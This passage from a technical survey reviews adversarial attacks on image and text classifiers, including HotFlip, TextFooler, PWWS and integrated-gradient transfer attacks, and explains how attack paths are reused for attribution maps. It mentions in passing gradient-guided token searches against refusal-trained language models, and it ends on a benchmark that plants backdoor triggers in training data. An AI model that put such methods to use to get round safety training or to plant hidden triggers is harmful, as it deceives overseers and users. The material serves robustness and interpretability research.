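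These results show that an attacker can find a decisive pixel without gradients. The search is still guided by a kind of importance score, because every trial measures how a full-sized change to some pixel affects the output. This measurement is more direct than a derivative, which only predicts the effect of a large change from the effect of a tiny one. Trial and error is practical for one pixel, which takes five numbers to specify, but changing 32 pixels would require a search over 160 numbers. The two approaches may also expose different weaknesses. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist a one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

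### Swapping words

An attack on text has to choose which words to change, because it cannot change every word by a tiny amount, as an attack on an image can with pixels. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a step along the gradient nearly always ends at a point that is not the embedding of any word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason that attacks on images do not carry over directly to text.

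Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, keep the gradient but use it only to compare swaps that are actually available. The estimated increase in the loss from replacing one word by another is

(new embedding − old embedding) · gradient.

Suppose a classifier correctly rates "a good film" as positive. Let the embedding of "good" be (0.8, 0.1), and let the gradient of the loss at that position be (−2, 1). Moving by a tenth of the gradient would lead to (0.6, 0.2), where there is no word. The attacker therefore scores three real alternatives:

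| New word | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.5, 0.2) | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| decent | (0.7, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| great | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5 |

"Fine" is the best swap. One forward and one backward run of the network can estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position, whereas testing them all would take a separate run for each. The score has the same form as gradient times input, except that the replacement word takes the place of zero and the sign is reversed. Because the estimate is a linear prediction for a large change in the input, it can be inaccurate, so HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps several promising sequences of swaps as candidates.

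Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their attack, HotFlip, mainly on a news classifier that reads text character by character. HotFlip fooled it on more than 90% of articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. For wrong answers at 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. It was far more successful than random character changes, but that comparison does not show how much choosing where to edit helped, because HotFlip also chooses the new character. Researchers have since used gradient-guided searches over tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to attack models trained to refuse harmful requests.

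### Ranking words by deletion

Many attackers can see a model's output probabilities but not its gradients. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, measures the importance of a word by deleting it:

importance of w = F_Y(text) − F_Y(text without w),

where F_Y is the model's output for its original label Y. If the deletion itself changes the label, the rise in the new label's output is added. TextFooler then works through the words from most to least important. For each it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much by an automatic measure, and inserts the one that hurts the model most. Once some substitute flips the label, it picks the one closest in meaning and stops.

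Jin and colleagues used importance scores to choose which words to change in an attack on BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to classify texts. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed. On longer film reviews, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% changed.

PWWS, the method of Ren and colleagues, ranks words slightly differently. It replaces each word with a marker for an unknown word and records the drop in the true label's probability, called the word's saliency. For each word, it also finds the synonym that lowers that probability most. It then applies a softmax to the saliencies of all the words in the text and ranks each word by the result multiplied by the drop its synonym causes. On long film reviews, PWWS reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words.

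The two factors measure different things. Deleting the word "masterpiece" from a review may greatly reduce the model's confidence in its classification, but if no permitted synonym reduces it, the word is useless to the attacker.

### What the ranking contributes

As a control, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words and chose substitutes as before, but picked the words to change at random. BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they picked words by importance. It was 80.8% instead of 12.5% on news articles, and 59.2% instead of 4.0% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues concluded that the ranking was crucial.

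In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller effect. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, using three sources of substitute words: neighbours in an embedding space, and the dictionaries HowNet and WordNet. Within each source, they changed only the search and kept the rules for acceptable edits the same. Each attack continued until the label flipped or the words ran out.

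| Order of attack | Success, embedding neighbours | Success, HowNet | Success, WordNet | Words changed, HowNet | Queries to the model, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.9% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 7.46% | 279 |
| Size of gradient | 33.2% | 77.6% | 53.7% | 5.58% | 189 |
| Deletion | 33.7% | 91.9% | 54.3% | 5.10% | 364 |
| PWWS | 35.3% | 95.1% | 58.2% | 3.11% | 1,300 |
| No ranking; tries every word at each step | 39.5% | 93.2% | 63.2% | 2.52% | 3,668 |

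Ranking by deletion beat random order by 19.6 percentage points with HowNet, but by only 3.8 with embedding neighbours and 0.4 with WordNet. Different stopping rules probably explain much of the disagreement with Jin and colleagues. Their random attacker had to stop after changing as many words as the ranked attack needed, while Yoo and colleagues' random attacker could continue and often succeeded eventually. If so, ranking mainly reduces the number of edits needed, which is useful for anyone who wants a minimal edit but is a smaller advantage than the 57-point gap on film reviews suggests.

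The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. An attacker who tests every substitute for every word at each step needs no importance score and makes about half as many edits as one who ranks words by the effect of deleting them, but uses ten times as many queries. The ranking saves queries by standing in for measurements of the edits' own effects. PWWS measures some of those effects in advance, and it falls between the other two methods in both edits and queries.

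Word saliency also added little in Ren and colleagues' own comparisons, where most of the damage came from choosing good substitutes. Replacing words with random synonyms left the convolutional network with 45.36% accuracy on long film reviews. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word, in reading order, lowered accuracy to 10.00%, and sorting the words by saliency first lowered it to 9.64%. Over six combinations of model and dataset, saliency order did better than reading order in three, worse in two and equally well in one.

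Gradient size is the least reliable of the rankings. On the sentence-pair task with HowNet substitutes, Yoo and colleagues' attacks succeeded 68.4% of the time when they ranked words by gradient size and 82.6% when they took words in random order. A plausible reason is that gradient size measures how much the loss could change if the embedding moved in the best direction, and the available synonyms may all lie in other directions. HotFlip's score avoids this problem by accounting for each substitute's direction.

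The choice of permitted edits matters more than any of these rankings. Among attacks that used deletion ranking on Yelp reviews, success ranged from 33.7% to 91.9% depending on where the substitutes came from. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words under strict limits on meaning and grammar, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. Looser limits make an attack look stronger, but they also allow edits that change the text's meaning, in which case the model may be right to change its answer.

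Researchers disagree about how often these substitutions preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of original and altered film reviews from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), and the average was 0.91. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT, and estimated that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. The two groups measured different things, since a review can keep its overall verdict when one of its words is replaced by a poor synonym. But the second result weakens the claim that these attacks expose errors on ordinary text. Hauser and colleagues also reduced the success rate of the best attacks to below 5% by training on similar substitutions and adding a further processing step.

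## Path and layer attributions used to make attacks transfer

The Jacobian-based attack needs the weights of the network it attacks, and TextFooler needs the model's output probabilities. An attacker who has neither can build adversarial examples on their own model, the source, and hope that they transfer to the target. Examples built with repeated sign steps fool the source almost every time but often fail on other networks, because they exploit details of the source's gradient. To improve transfer, several attacks replace the gradient with an attribution averaged over many inputs.

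### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 as a way to explain predictions. The user chooses a baseline r, an input that carries no information, usually a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages each feature's derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

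IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + η(x − r))/∂xᵢ dη.

The variable η runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, programs approximate the integral with the mean of a few dozen gradients at evenly spaced points. The attributions add up to the change in score, f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness.

Suppose an applicant to the bank that counts income only up to 0.6 has income 0.8, debt 0.2 and years employed 0.5. Her score is 0.5, and a baseline of three zeros scores −0.75. The plain gradient for income is zero at her values. Along the path from the baseline to her values, however, the derivative with respect to income is 2 for the first three quarters, until income reaches 0.6, and 0 after that. The average is 1.5, so income gets an attribution of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Debt gets −0.2 and years employed gets 0.25. The three attributions add up to 1.25, the difference between the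 two scores.

### Why a path average might transfer

The loan model with a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000·x3) shows how averaging could help. For the refused applicant, the ripple makes the sign step lower years employed, which is also the wrong move at a second bank that uses the same formula without the ripple. Over the whole path, the ripple contributes only 0.01·sin(500), or about −0.005. The attribution for years employed is therefore 0.245 instead of 0.25, so the attacker raises years employed, which helps at both banks.

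Completeness offers a more general reason. If two networks give similar scores to a photograph and to a black image, their attributions must add up to similar totals, although they may be divided differently among the pixels. In *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that integrated gradients are more alike across models than plain gradients are, even between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

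They also credit implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input have the same integrated gradients, however they are built. But plain gradients also have this property, because a function's derivatives depend only on the function. The property therefore cannot explain why attacks that use integrated gradients transfer better.

### Replacing the gradient in the sign step

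Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, put the attribution directly into the sign step. Their attack, TAIG, takes a source network, a labelled image and a limit ε on the largest change to any pixel. It returns an altered image within that limit, after repeating the step

new image = current image − α · sign(IG),

where IG attributes the true class's score and α is the step size. The straight-path version, TAIG-S, averages 30 gradients between a black image and the current one. The random-path version, TAIG-R, bends the line at its turning points by adding noise of up to ε to each pixel, then sums the integrated gradients of the segments. Completeness still holds, because the scores at the intermediate points cancel.

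Taking only the sign of the integrated gradients discards much of what makes them an attribution. With a black baseline, xᵢ − rᵢ is never negative, so multiplying by it cannot reverse a sign. TAIG-S therefore uses the sign of the average gradient over progressively darker copies of the image, and leaves only fully black pixels unchanged. A white baseline would reverse the signs, so the same formula would strengthen the true class.

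Huang and Kong built their adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception-v3, PNASNet, SENet, DenseNet and MobileNet. With ε = 16/255, TAIG-S fooled these targets 63.8% of the time on average, and TAIG-R 88.2%. To compare with plain gradients, they took an existing attack that uses randomly resized images and replaced only the gradient. Average success rose from 52.7% with the plain gradient to 74.6% with TAIG-S's straight path and 91.9% with TAIG-R's random path.

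The improvement takes more computation. Each integrated step needs 30 gradients, so 100 steps need 3,000 gradients instead of 100. Huang and Kong also ran two other attacks with 3,000 gradients each. One averages gradients over five rescaled copies of the image and reached 56.0%. The other, LinBP, skips some of the network's ReLUs when computing derivatives and reached 85.1%, close to TAIG-R's result.

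### Attacking the neurons of a middle layer

The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, divides the output among the neurons of a middle layer instead of the pixels. If yⱼ is the activation of neuron j and F is the network's output, the neuron's share is

Aⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dη.

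The first derivative measures how the neuron affects the output, and the second how a pixel affects the neuron. Computing both for every neuron would take nearly a million gradient operations at each point on the path. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the neuron's effect on the output and the image's effect on the neuron are uncorrelated along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages, which gives

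Aⱼ ≈ (yⱼ − yⱼ′) · IAⱼ.

Here yⱼ′ is the neuron's activation on the black image, and IAⱼ is the average derivative of the output with respect to the neuron. One gradient operation per point now gives the derivatives for every neuron in the layer.

Suppose one neuron's activation rises from 1 on the black image to 3 on a photograph of a mouse, with an average derivative of 0.5. Its share of the "mouse" output is then 2 × 0.5 = 1. A second neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2 with an average derivative of −0.2, so its share is 2 × −0.2 = −0.4. The attack changes the pixels to make the sum of all the shares as small as possible, which suppresses the first neuron and strengthens the second.

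NAA takes the same inputs as TAIG, plus a choice of layer, and returns an image within the same kind of limit. It computes the averages once, from 30 gradients, and then takes ten steps. This requires about 40 gradients per image, compared with ten for the plain-gradient baseline and 300 for an attack that recomputes a 30-point path at every step.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' success rates for adversarial examples built on Inception-v3. The baseline uses momentum, which steadies the update direction by adding a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one. A third attack, FIA, also weights neurons, but it computes the weights by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the image instead of along a path.

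| Target | Momentum with plain gradients | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 41.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 39.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 32.7% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| Three adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 models combined | 8.1% | 20.0% | 31.5% |

FIA already achieved most of the gain over plain gradients on ordinary targets. The path made a larger difference on adversarially trained targets. Attacks on middle layers also transferred better than attacks on early or late ones, although attacks on late layers fooled the source model most often. Zhang and colleagues think late layers hold features too specific to the source model.

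"Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks" gives two reasons for NAA's success: its attributions reflect each neuron's real influence, and its independence assumption keeps the attack from overfitting the source model. These reasons are in tension, because the assumption makes the attributions less exact. A comparison with exact attributions on a small network would show which reason matters, but the paper does not report one.

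### Momentum and other paths

Ma and colleagues added momentum to integrated gradients to make MIG. With DeiT-B, a vision transformer, as the source, MIG's average success rate was 30.1 percentage points higher than that of momentum with plain gradients on three convolutional networks, and 21.9 points higher on five vision transformers. According to their *Supplementary Material for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), computing 20 path points in one batch takes only three times as long as computing one, and cutting the number to six lowers success by 1.9 points. Success still depends on the target's architecture, as examples built on the transformer ViT-B fooled its larger relative ViT-L 83.7% of the time but the convolutional network ConvNeXt only 47.2%.

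Other refinements change the path. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) computes neuron attributions along the path of an attack, which takes noisy sign steps, instead of along a straight line from a black image. It reports an average improvement of 7.1% over NAA on adversarially trained targets. MuMoDIG, an extension of MIG, integrates along several paths from different baselines and makes each path monotonic, so that each pixel's value only rises or only falls. It uses more varied paths because, according to the paper, points on one straight line are too alike to prevent overfitting.

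### Results from independent benchmarks

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put ten attacks into one codebase in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* and classed NAA, DANAA and MIG as methods that exploit similarities between models. They published no success rates, so they did not test this classification. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. For the attacks below, they used ResNet-50 as the source model, 1,000 images, ten steps and ε = 16/255.

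| Attack | Success on VGG-16 | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign step | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| TAIG | 48.3% | 12.1% |
| Momentum with plain gradients | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| NAA | 61.6% | 19.5% |
| MIG | 69.0% | 24.8% |
| SIM (momentum, gradients averaged over rescaled copies) | 70.2% | 24.5% |
| DANAA | 86.3% | 23.4% |
| RPA (neuron weights from copies with masked patches) | 85.8% | 35.9% |
| MuMoDIG | 87.4% | 45.4% |
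| OPS (random transformations and perturbations) | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Integrated gradients still beat plain ones, both with momentum and without it (TAIG against the repeated sign step). But NAA beats the momentum baseline by only 4 or 5 points on these two targets, compared with about 44 points on Inception-v4 in the original paper. NAA fooled ResNet-50 itself only 84.7% of the time, so the benchmark may have used a poor choice of layer or settings for it. The strongest attack, OPS, uses no attribution at all. Wang and colleagues warn that some earlier studies may have used inadequate baselines.

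The choice of source can also make transfer look weaker than it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that allowing attackers to use defended sources as well as undefended ones multiplies the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

### Shared features or a smoother gradient

Huang and Kong offer two explanations for why TAIG transfers. One is that networks trained for the same task probably rely on similar features, which integrated gradients may find. The other is that averaging may just remove quirks of the source model's gradient, as any other average would.

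The benchmark results favour smoothing as the explanation for why attacks on pixels transfer. SIM computes no attribution, yet its success rates are within 1.2 percentage points of MIG's on each of the 12 models other than the source. This is expected from the algebra, because the sign step reduces MIG to almost the same average over darkened images as SIM. Darkening is not essential either. VMI-FGSM and GRA, which average gradients over small random changes to the image, had mean success rates of 52.7% and 67.9% across all 13 models, against 47.9% for MIG, although the benchmark did not equalise the number of gradients.

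More accurate attributions do not seem to make attacks transfer much better. When Huang and Kong raised the number of points on the straight path from 20 to 70, average success at ε = 8/255 went from 33.5% to 33.3%. Attacks using the random path, which adds noise, transferred far better than those using the straight path. LinBP's success also suggests that accuracy matters little, since it smooths the network without computing attributions.

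Smoothing does not explain as fully why attacks on a middle layer transfer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack that distorted all the neurons, regardless of whether they helped the true class, transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 in 61.3% of cases, compared with 85.0% for NAA. Knowing which neurons support the prediction therefore seems useful, but FIA and RPA provide that information without using a path.

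The two explanations can also both be true, because removing noise helps transfer only if the remaining direction works on the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that sharing later components is not enough to make attacks transfer between defended systems. Transfer grows stronger only when the parts that differ are sensitive in similar ways.

A fairer test would fix the number of gradients and the step rule, and vary only whether the gradients come from darkened copies, noisy copies, or a path from an unrelated photograph. Huang and Kong's comparison with rescaled copies comes closest. With equal numbers of gradients, the straight path scored 63.8% and the rescaled copies scored 56.0%, but both methods average over rescaled images, so the result cannot distinguish between the explanations.

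A more direct experiment would use artificial images with two known cues, one that both networks use and one that only the source uses. If integrated gradients find shared features, they should shift the attack towards the shared cue more than an equally smooth average of gradients from noisy copies of the image does. If they only smooth the gradient, both methods should divide the attack between the cues in about the same way. Neither Huang and Kong nor Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment.

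## Explanations computed by attacking the model

Integrated gradients need a baseline, usually a black image, which works poorly for dark objects. A pixel that is already black does not change along the path from the baseline, so its attribution is zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) shows this with an Indian elephant standing in shadow, where the map leaves most of the body blank. An adversarial attack can supply a less arbitrary baseline, a version of the photograph that looks the same but gets a different label. The path between the two images must include whatever changed the decision.

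### Attributions summed along an attack

Pan and colleagues call their method Adversarial Gradient Integration, or AGI. It picks a wrong class i and attacks the image with repeated sign steps until the network predicts that class or the attack reaches a maximum number of steps. Each round makes three updates:

step = ε · sign(∇fᵢ)

attribution = attribution − ∇f_t × step

image = image + step

Here fᵢ is the network's output for the wrong class, f_t is its output for the true class, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. A pixel's attribution grows when changing the pixel lowers the true class's output. Over the whole path, the attributions sum to roughly the total fall in that output. AGI repeats this for 20 randomly chosen wrong classes and adds the maps.

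Maps for a single wrong class can differ depending on the class. In one example, the map that distinguishes a koala from toilet tissue highlights only the koala, while the map that distinguishes the koala from a polecat also highlights the tree trunk, perhaps because polecats do not live in trees.

In the loan model, AGI's sign steps take the refused applicant to the decision boundary after moving each feature by 0.286. If the output for refusal is minus the loan score, AGI attributes 0.571 to income, 0.286 to debt and 0.143 to years employed. These are the sizes of the three derivatives, scaled to add up to 1, so in a linear model AGI ranks the features as the plain gradient does and shows what would overturn the refusal. In a deep network the gradient changes along the path, so the map contains more information, but it still describes a way to change the decision.

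Researchers usually grade such maps with two scores. For the insertion score, they start from a blank image, add pixels back from highest to lowest attribution, and average the class's probability along the way. For the deletion score, they start from the full image and remove pixels in the same order. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

On Inception-v3, AGI's insertion score was 0.561, compared with 0.294 for integrated gradients and 0.537 for the plain gradient. On ResNet-152, the three scores were 0.503, 0.262 and 0.407. AGI did worse on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.048 and 0.060 on the two networks against 0.032 and 0.030 for integrated gradients. Pan and colleagues give these differences little weight because adversarial effects make very small deletion scores uninformative.

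### The nearest boundary point as a baseline

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) relates gradients to the geometry of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and this direction describes the decision completely. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat segments. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of one of these segments into a region where the network has no boundary.

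Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) computes integrated gradients using the nearest input that the model classifies differently as the baseline. Finding that input exactly is computationally intractable for large networks, so BIG runs several attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, and uses the closest adversarial example they find.

For the loan applicant, the nearest boundary point under L2 gives attributions of 0.762 for income, 0.190 for debt and 0.048 for years employed. Under L1, income would receive all the attribution. BIG removes the arbitrary baseline, but its attributions depend on the norm that defines "nearest".

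Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. With an ordinary ResNet-50, 54% of BIG's attribution fell inside the box, compared with 50% for integrated gradients, 48% for AGI and 55% for gradients averaged over noisy copies. BIG's lead over integrated gradients was much larger in the share of attributions inside the box that were positive, at 87% against 51%. This larger lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because a minimal attack tends to move every pixel in the direction that lowers the class's output, which makes attributions positive whether or not the pixel belongs to the object.

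The two groups also disagree about the path. Pan and colleagues found that replacing AGI's curved path with a straight line scattered the highlights. Wang and colleagues object that a curved path can give different attributions to two features that play identical roles in the model.

*MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mainly made the approach faster. It attacks the loss without choosing a target class, stops when the label changes, and multiplies each step by the average of the gradients at its two ends. An attack usually takes three to ten steps, and the explanation reuses the gradients the attack has already computed. The table gives the paper's results for ResNet-50, with speeds measured on ImageNet.

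| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.030 | 6.8 |
| BIG | 0.291 | 0.049 | 0.37 |
| AGI | 0.370 | 0.038 | 0.28 |
| MFABA, steps along the gradient | 0.324 | 0.057 | 51.6 |

Another variant, AttEXplore, uses attacks designed to transfer to other models. In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it with nine attacks. On Inception-v3, the insertion score rose from 0.406 with the repeated sign step to 0.534 with MIG, which combines momentum with integrated gradients. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attacks that transfer better produce better explanations. However, SIA, which they also describe as highly transferable, scored only 0.395. The two best attacks, MIG and GRA, average gradients over darkened or slightly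 altered copies of the image, so smoothing may explain much of the gain here too.

### Masks that delete as little as possible

Another way to explain a decision is to find the smallest part of the image whose removal destroys it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value m between 0, which deletes it, and 1, which keeps it. To delete a pixel, they replace it with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of the image. They then use gradient descent to find the mask that minimises

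λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(edited image).

The sum measures how much the mask deletes, f_c is the probability of the class, and λ balances the two. The search is also run in reverse, to find the smallest region that preserves the class's probability when the rest is deleted.

The mask search has almost the same objective as an attacker, since it rewards a small change that causes a large drop in the class's probability. A mask for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and with so many values to adjust, the search finds the kind of change an attacker would use. One mask for a picture of a cup had structured swirls along the rim. Another added sharp artifacts to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Replacing masked pixels with a constant colour or noise made the problem worse than blurring them did, because constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily.

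Fong and Vedaldi suppress these patterns by restricting the mask:

- They optimise a mask of only 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold, which leaves no room for detail at the scale of single pixels.
- They penalise differences between neighbouring values, a quantity called total variation, so that fine patterns become expensive.
- They shift the image randomly by a few pixels at each step and minimise the average probability. A pattern that has to line up with particular pixels then stops working, while a patch over the object still does.

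Fong and Vedaldi tested the restricted masks by simplifying them further and applying them to 5,000 photographs, using all three kinds of deletion. The class's probability fell quickly with each kind, although the search had used only blur. A mask that depended on one peculiar pattern should have failed this test. The masks also revealed surprising evidence, such as a spoon that mattered more to the label "chocolate sauce" than the jar of sauce did.

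The free masks correctly showed that the network responded to the swirls. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artifacts explain part of its behaviour, but they wanted to explain how it behaves on ordinary images. They restricted the masks for this reason, although the smoothed masks work poorly on very small objects. *Explaining by Removing*, a review of removal-based methods (2020), calls these optimisation tricks "key to providing visually compelling explanations".

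*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaces the balance set by λ with a fixed mask area and searches for the best mask of that size. In one example, keeping about 15% of the image gave the class a higher score than keeping all of it. The rest of the image may have lowered the class's score, or the search may still have found a mask that exaggerated it.

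### Ranking features by the smallest attack that works

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) perturbs features instead of deleting them. It defines the robustness of a feature set S as the length of the smallest change to S that flips the decision, with all other features held fixed. If S contains the important features, a small change to S should be enough, and an attacker who must leave S fixed should need a large change to the other features.

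When only the loan applicant's income can change, an L2 change of 0.5 is enough to flip the model's decision. With income fixed, the smallest change that flips it lowers debt by 0.8 and raises years employed by 0.4, an L2 change of 0.894. Income is therefore the most important feature on both criteria.

To rank the pixels of an image, Hsieh and colleagues add pixels to S step by step, estimating robustness with a standard gradient attack. Two pixels may matter only in combination, so their main version, Greedy-AS, also tests candidates together with random sets of other pixels. Because the method doesn't have to turn pixels black, the ranking can include blank areas. On a handwritten 7, the explanation of why it is not a 9 highlights the empty upper left, where a stroke would close the loop. The explanation of why it is not a 2 highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would go.

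On handwritten digits, freezing the features that Greedy-AS ranked highest made attacks harder than freezing those of any other method. Average robustness with Greedy-AS was 98.0, against 88.0 for the plain gradient and 64.4 for a random order. This lead is expected because Greedy-AS optimises robustness directly. The plain gradient's lead over integrated gradients and several more elaborate methods is more interesting.

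### Rewriting text until the label changes

Deleting words often leaves broken sentences, so Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, have a language model rewrite them. Like HotFlip, MiCE uses the classifier's gradients, but only to choose which words to replace. It works in two stages:

1. MiCE hides the words with the largest gradients in training texts and trains the language model T5 to fill the gaps, given the text's label.
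2. To explain a decision, it hides words in the same way, gives T5 the label it wants instead, and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps. It searches for the smallest share of hidden words that works, keeps the three most promising texts, and stops when the classifier's label flips.

In one reading-comprehension example, the classifier answers that Ann will travel by train. MiCE changes "the train station" to "your home on foot", and the answer becomes "on foot".

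The table compares selecting words by gradient with selecting them at random. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, as a share of the original length.

| Task | Labels flipped, gradient | Labels flipped, random | Size of edit, gradient | Size of edit, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| News topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
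| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 79.9% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

Gradients therefore help, but these edits are not minimal by an attacker's standard. TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words in long film reviews. It was tested on different classifiers, and it also has a different aim. TextFooler tries to keep the review's meaning, while T5 tries to write a review that deserves the new label. When T5 succeeds, the classifier is right to change its answer, and the edit may reveal as much about film reviews as about the classifier. Giving T5 the label also makes its edits much smaller. When Ross and colleagues withheld the label in both stages, the average edit grew to 36.9%.

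A chatbot can also state a counterfactual about its own decision, without any search. After judging a patient to be at high risk, it might say that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests such statements by giving the altered case back to the model. Each case is both a text and a row in a table, so the size of a change can be measured. The best models' statements were almost always valid, meaning that the altered case did get the other decision, but the changes to the case were far larger than necessary. When the models were asked for minimal changes, smaller changes were less often valid.

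Validity alone is a weak test of self-knowledge. A model that refused our loan applicant could correctly predict that it would have approved an income of 1, although 0.7 would have been enough. Anyone who knows that banks prefer high incomes could make the same prediction, but naming 0.7 requires knowing where this model's boundary lies.

### What deletion and insertion scores reward

Both scores depend on the network's outputs for images unlike any it saw in training. Deletion in particular gives a better score whenever removing pixels lowers the output, whether those pixels were behind the decision or their removal merely disrupts the network. Hsieh and colleagues report ImageNet scores that show how serious the problem is. Their test replaces pixels with random values and uses a different scale from the scores above.

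| Ranking of pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 28.1 | 143.3 |
| Random order | 31.7 | 314.8 |
| Plain gradient | 86.2 | 276.8 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 136.0 | 615.1 |
| Greedy-AS | 183.7 | 219.5 |

SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution across many combinations of features, has the best deletion score but a worse insertion score than random order. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its noisy maps pick out adversarial artifacts. Fong and Vedaldi's mask has the opposite pattern, with a deletion score almost twice as bad as random order. This is probably because scattered noise spoils the whole photograph, while noise in one compact patch leaves the rest readable. If so, the deletion score favours speckled maps over compact ones, regardless of which are correct.

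AGI, BIG and MFABA all have worse deletion scores than integrated gradients, although explanations built from attacks might be expected to exploit this weakness. They do better on insertion, where isolated weak spots help less because a few pixels have to restore the class on an otherwise blank image. The 15% region that outscored its whole photograph suggests that optimisation can exploit insertion too. Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the main score for AttEXplore because adversarial effects can distort deletion. Their argument is reasonable, but it also favours their own method.

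The tests can be circular in other ways too. Greedy-AS looks for features that protect a prediction against the worst small change. Hsieh and colleagues point out that this roughly optimises a bound on the insertion and deletion scores, so its good results on both are not independent confirmation. Hsieh and colleagues also found that integrated gradients and SHAP, which used a baseline of zero, scored much better when the test filled deleted pixels with values near zero than when it used bright ones. A high score can therefore come partly from the explanation and the test using similar values for missing pixels.

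The same method's scores vary widely between papers, so comparisons across papers mean little. For example, the plain gradient's insertion score on Inception-v3 is 0.537 in Pan and colleagues' tests, 0.279 in the MFABA paper and 0.198 in the AttEXplore paper.

### A benchmark with a known cause

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) plant the cause of a network's decision so that they know the correct explanation. They add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and give those images a chosen wrong label. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns the chosen label to almost any image that contains the trigger.

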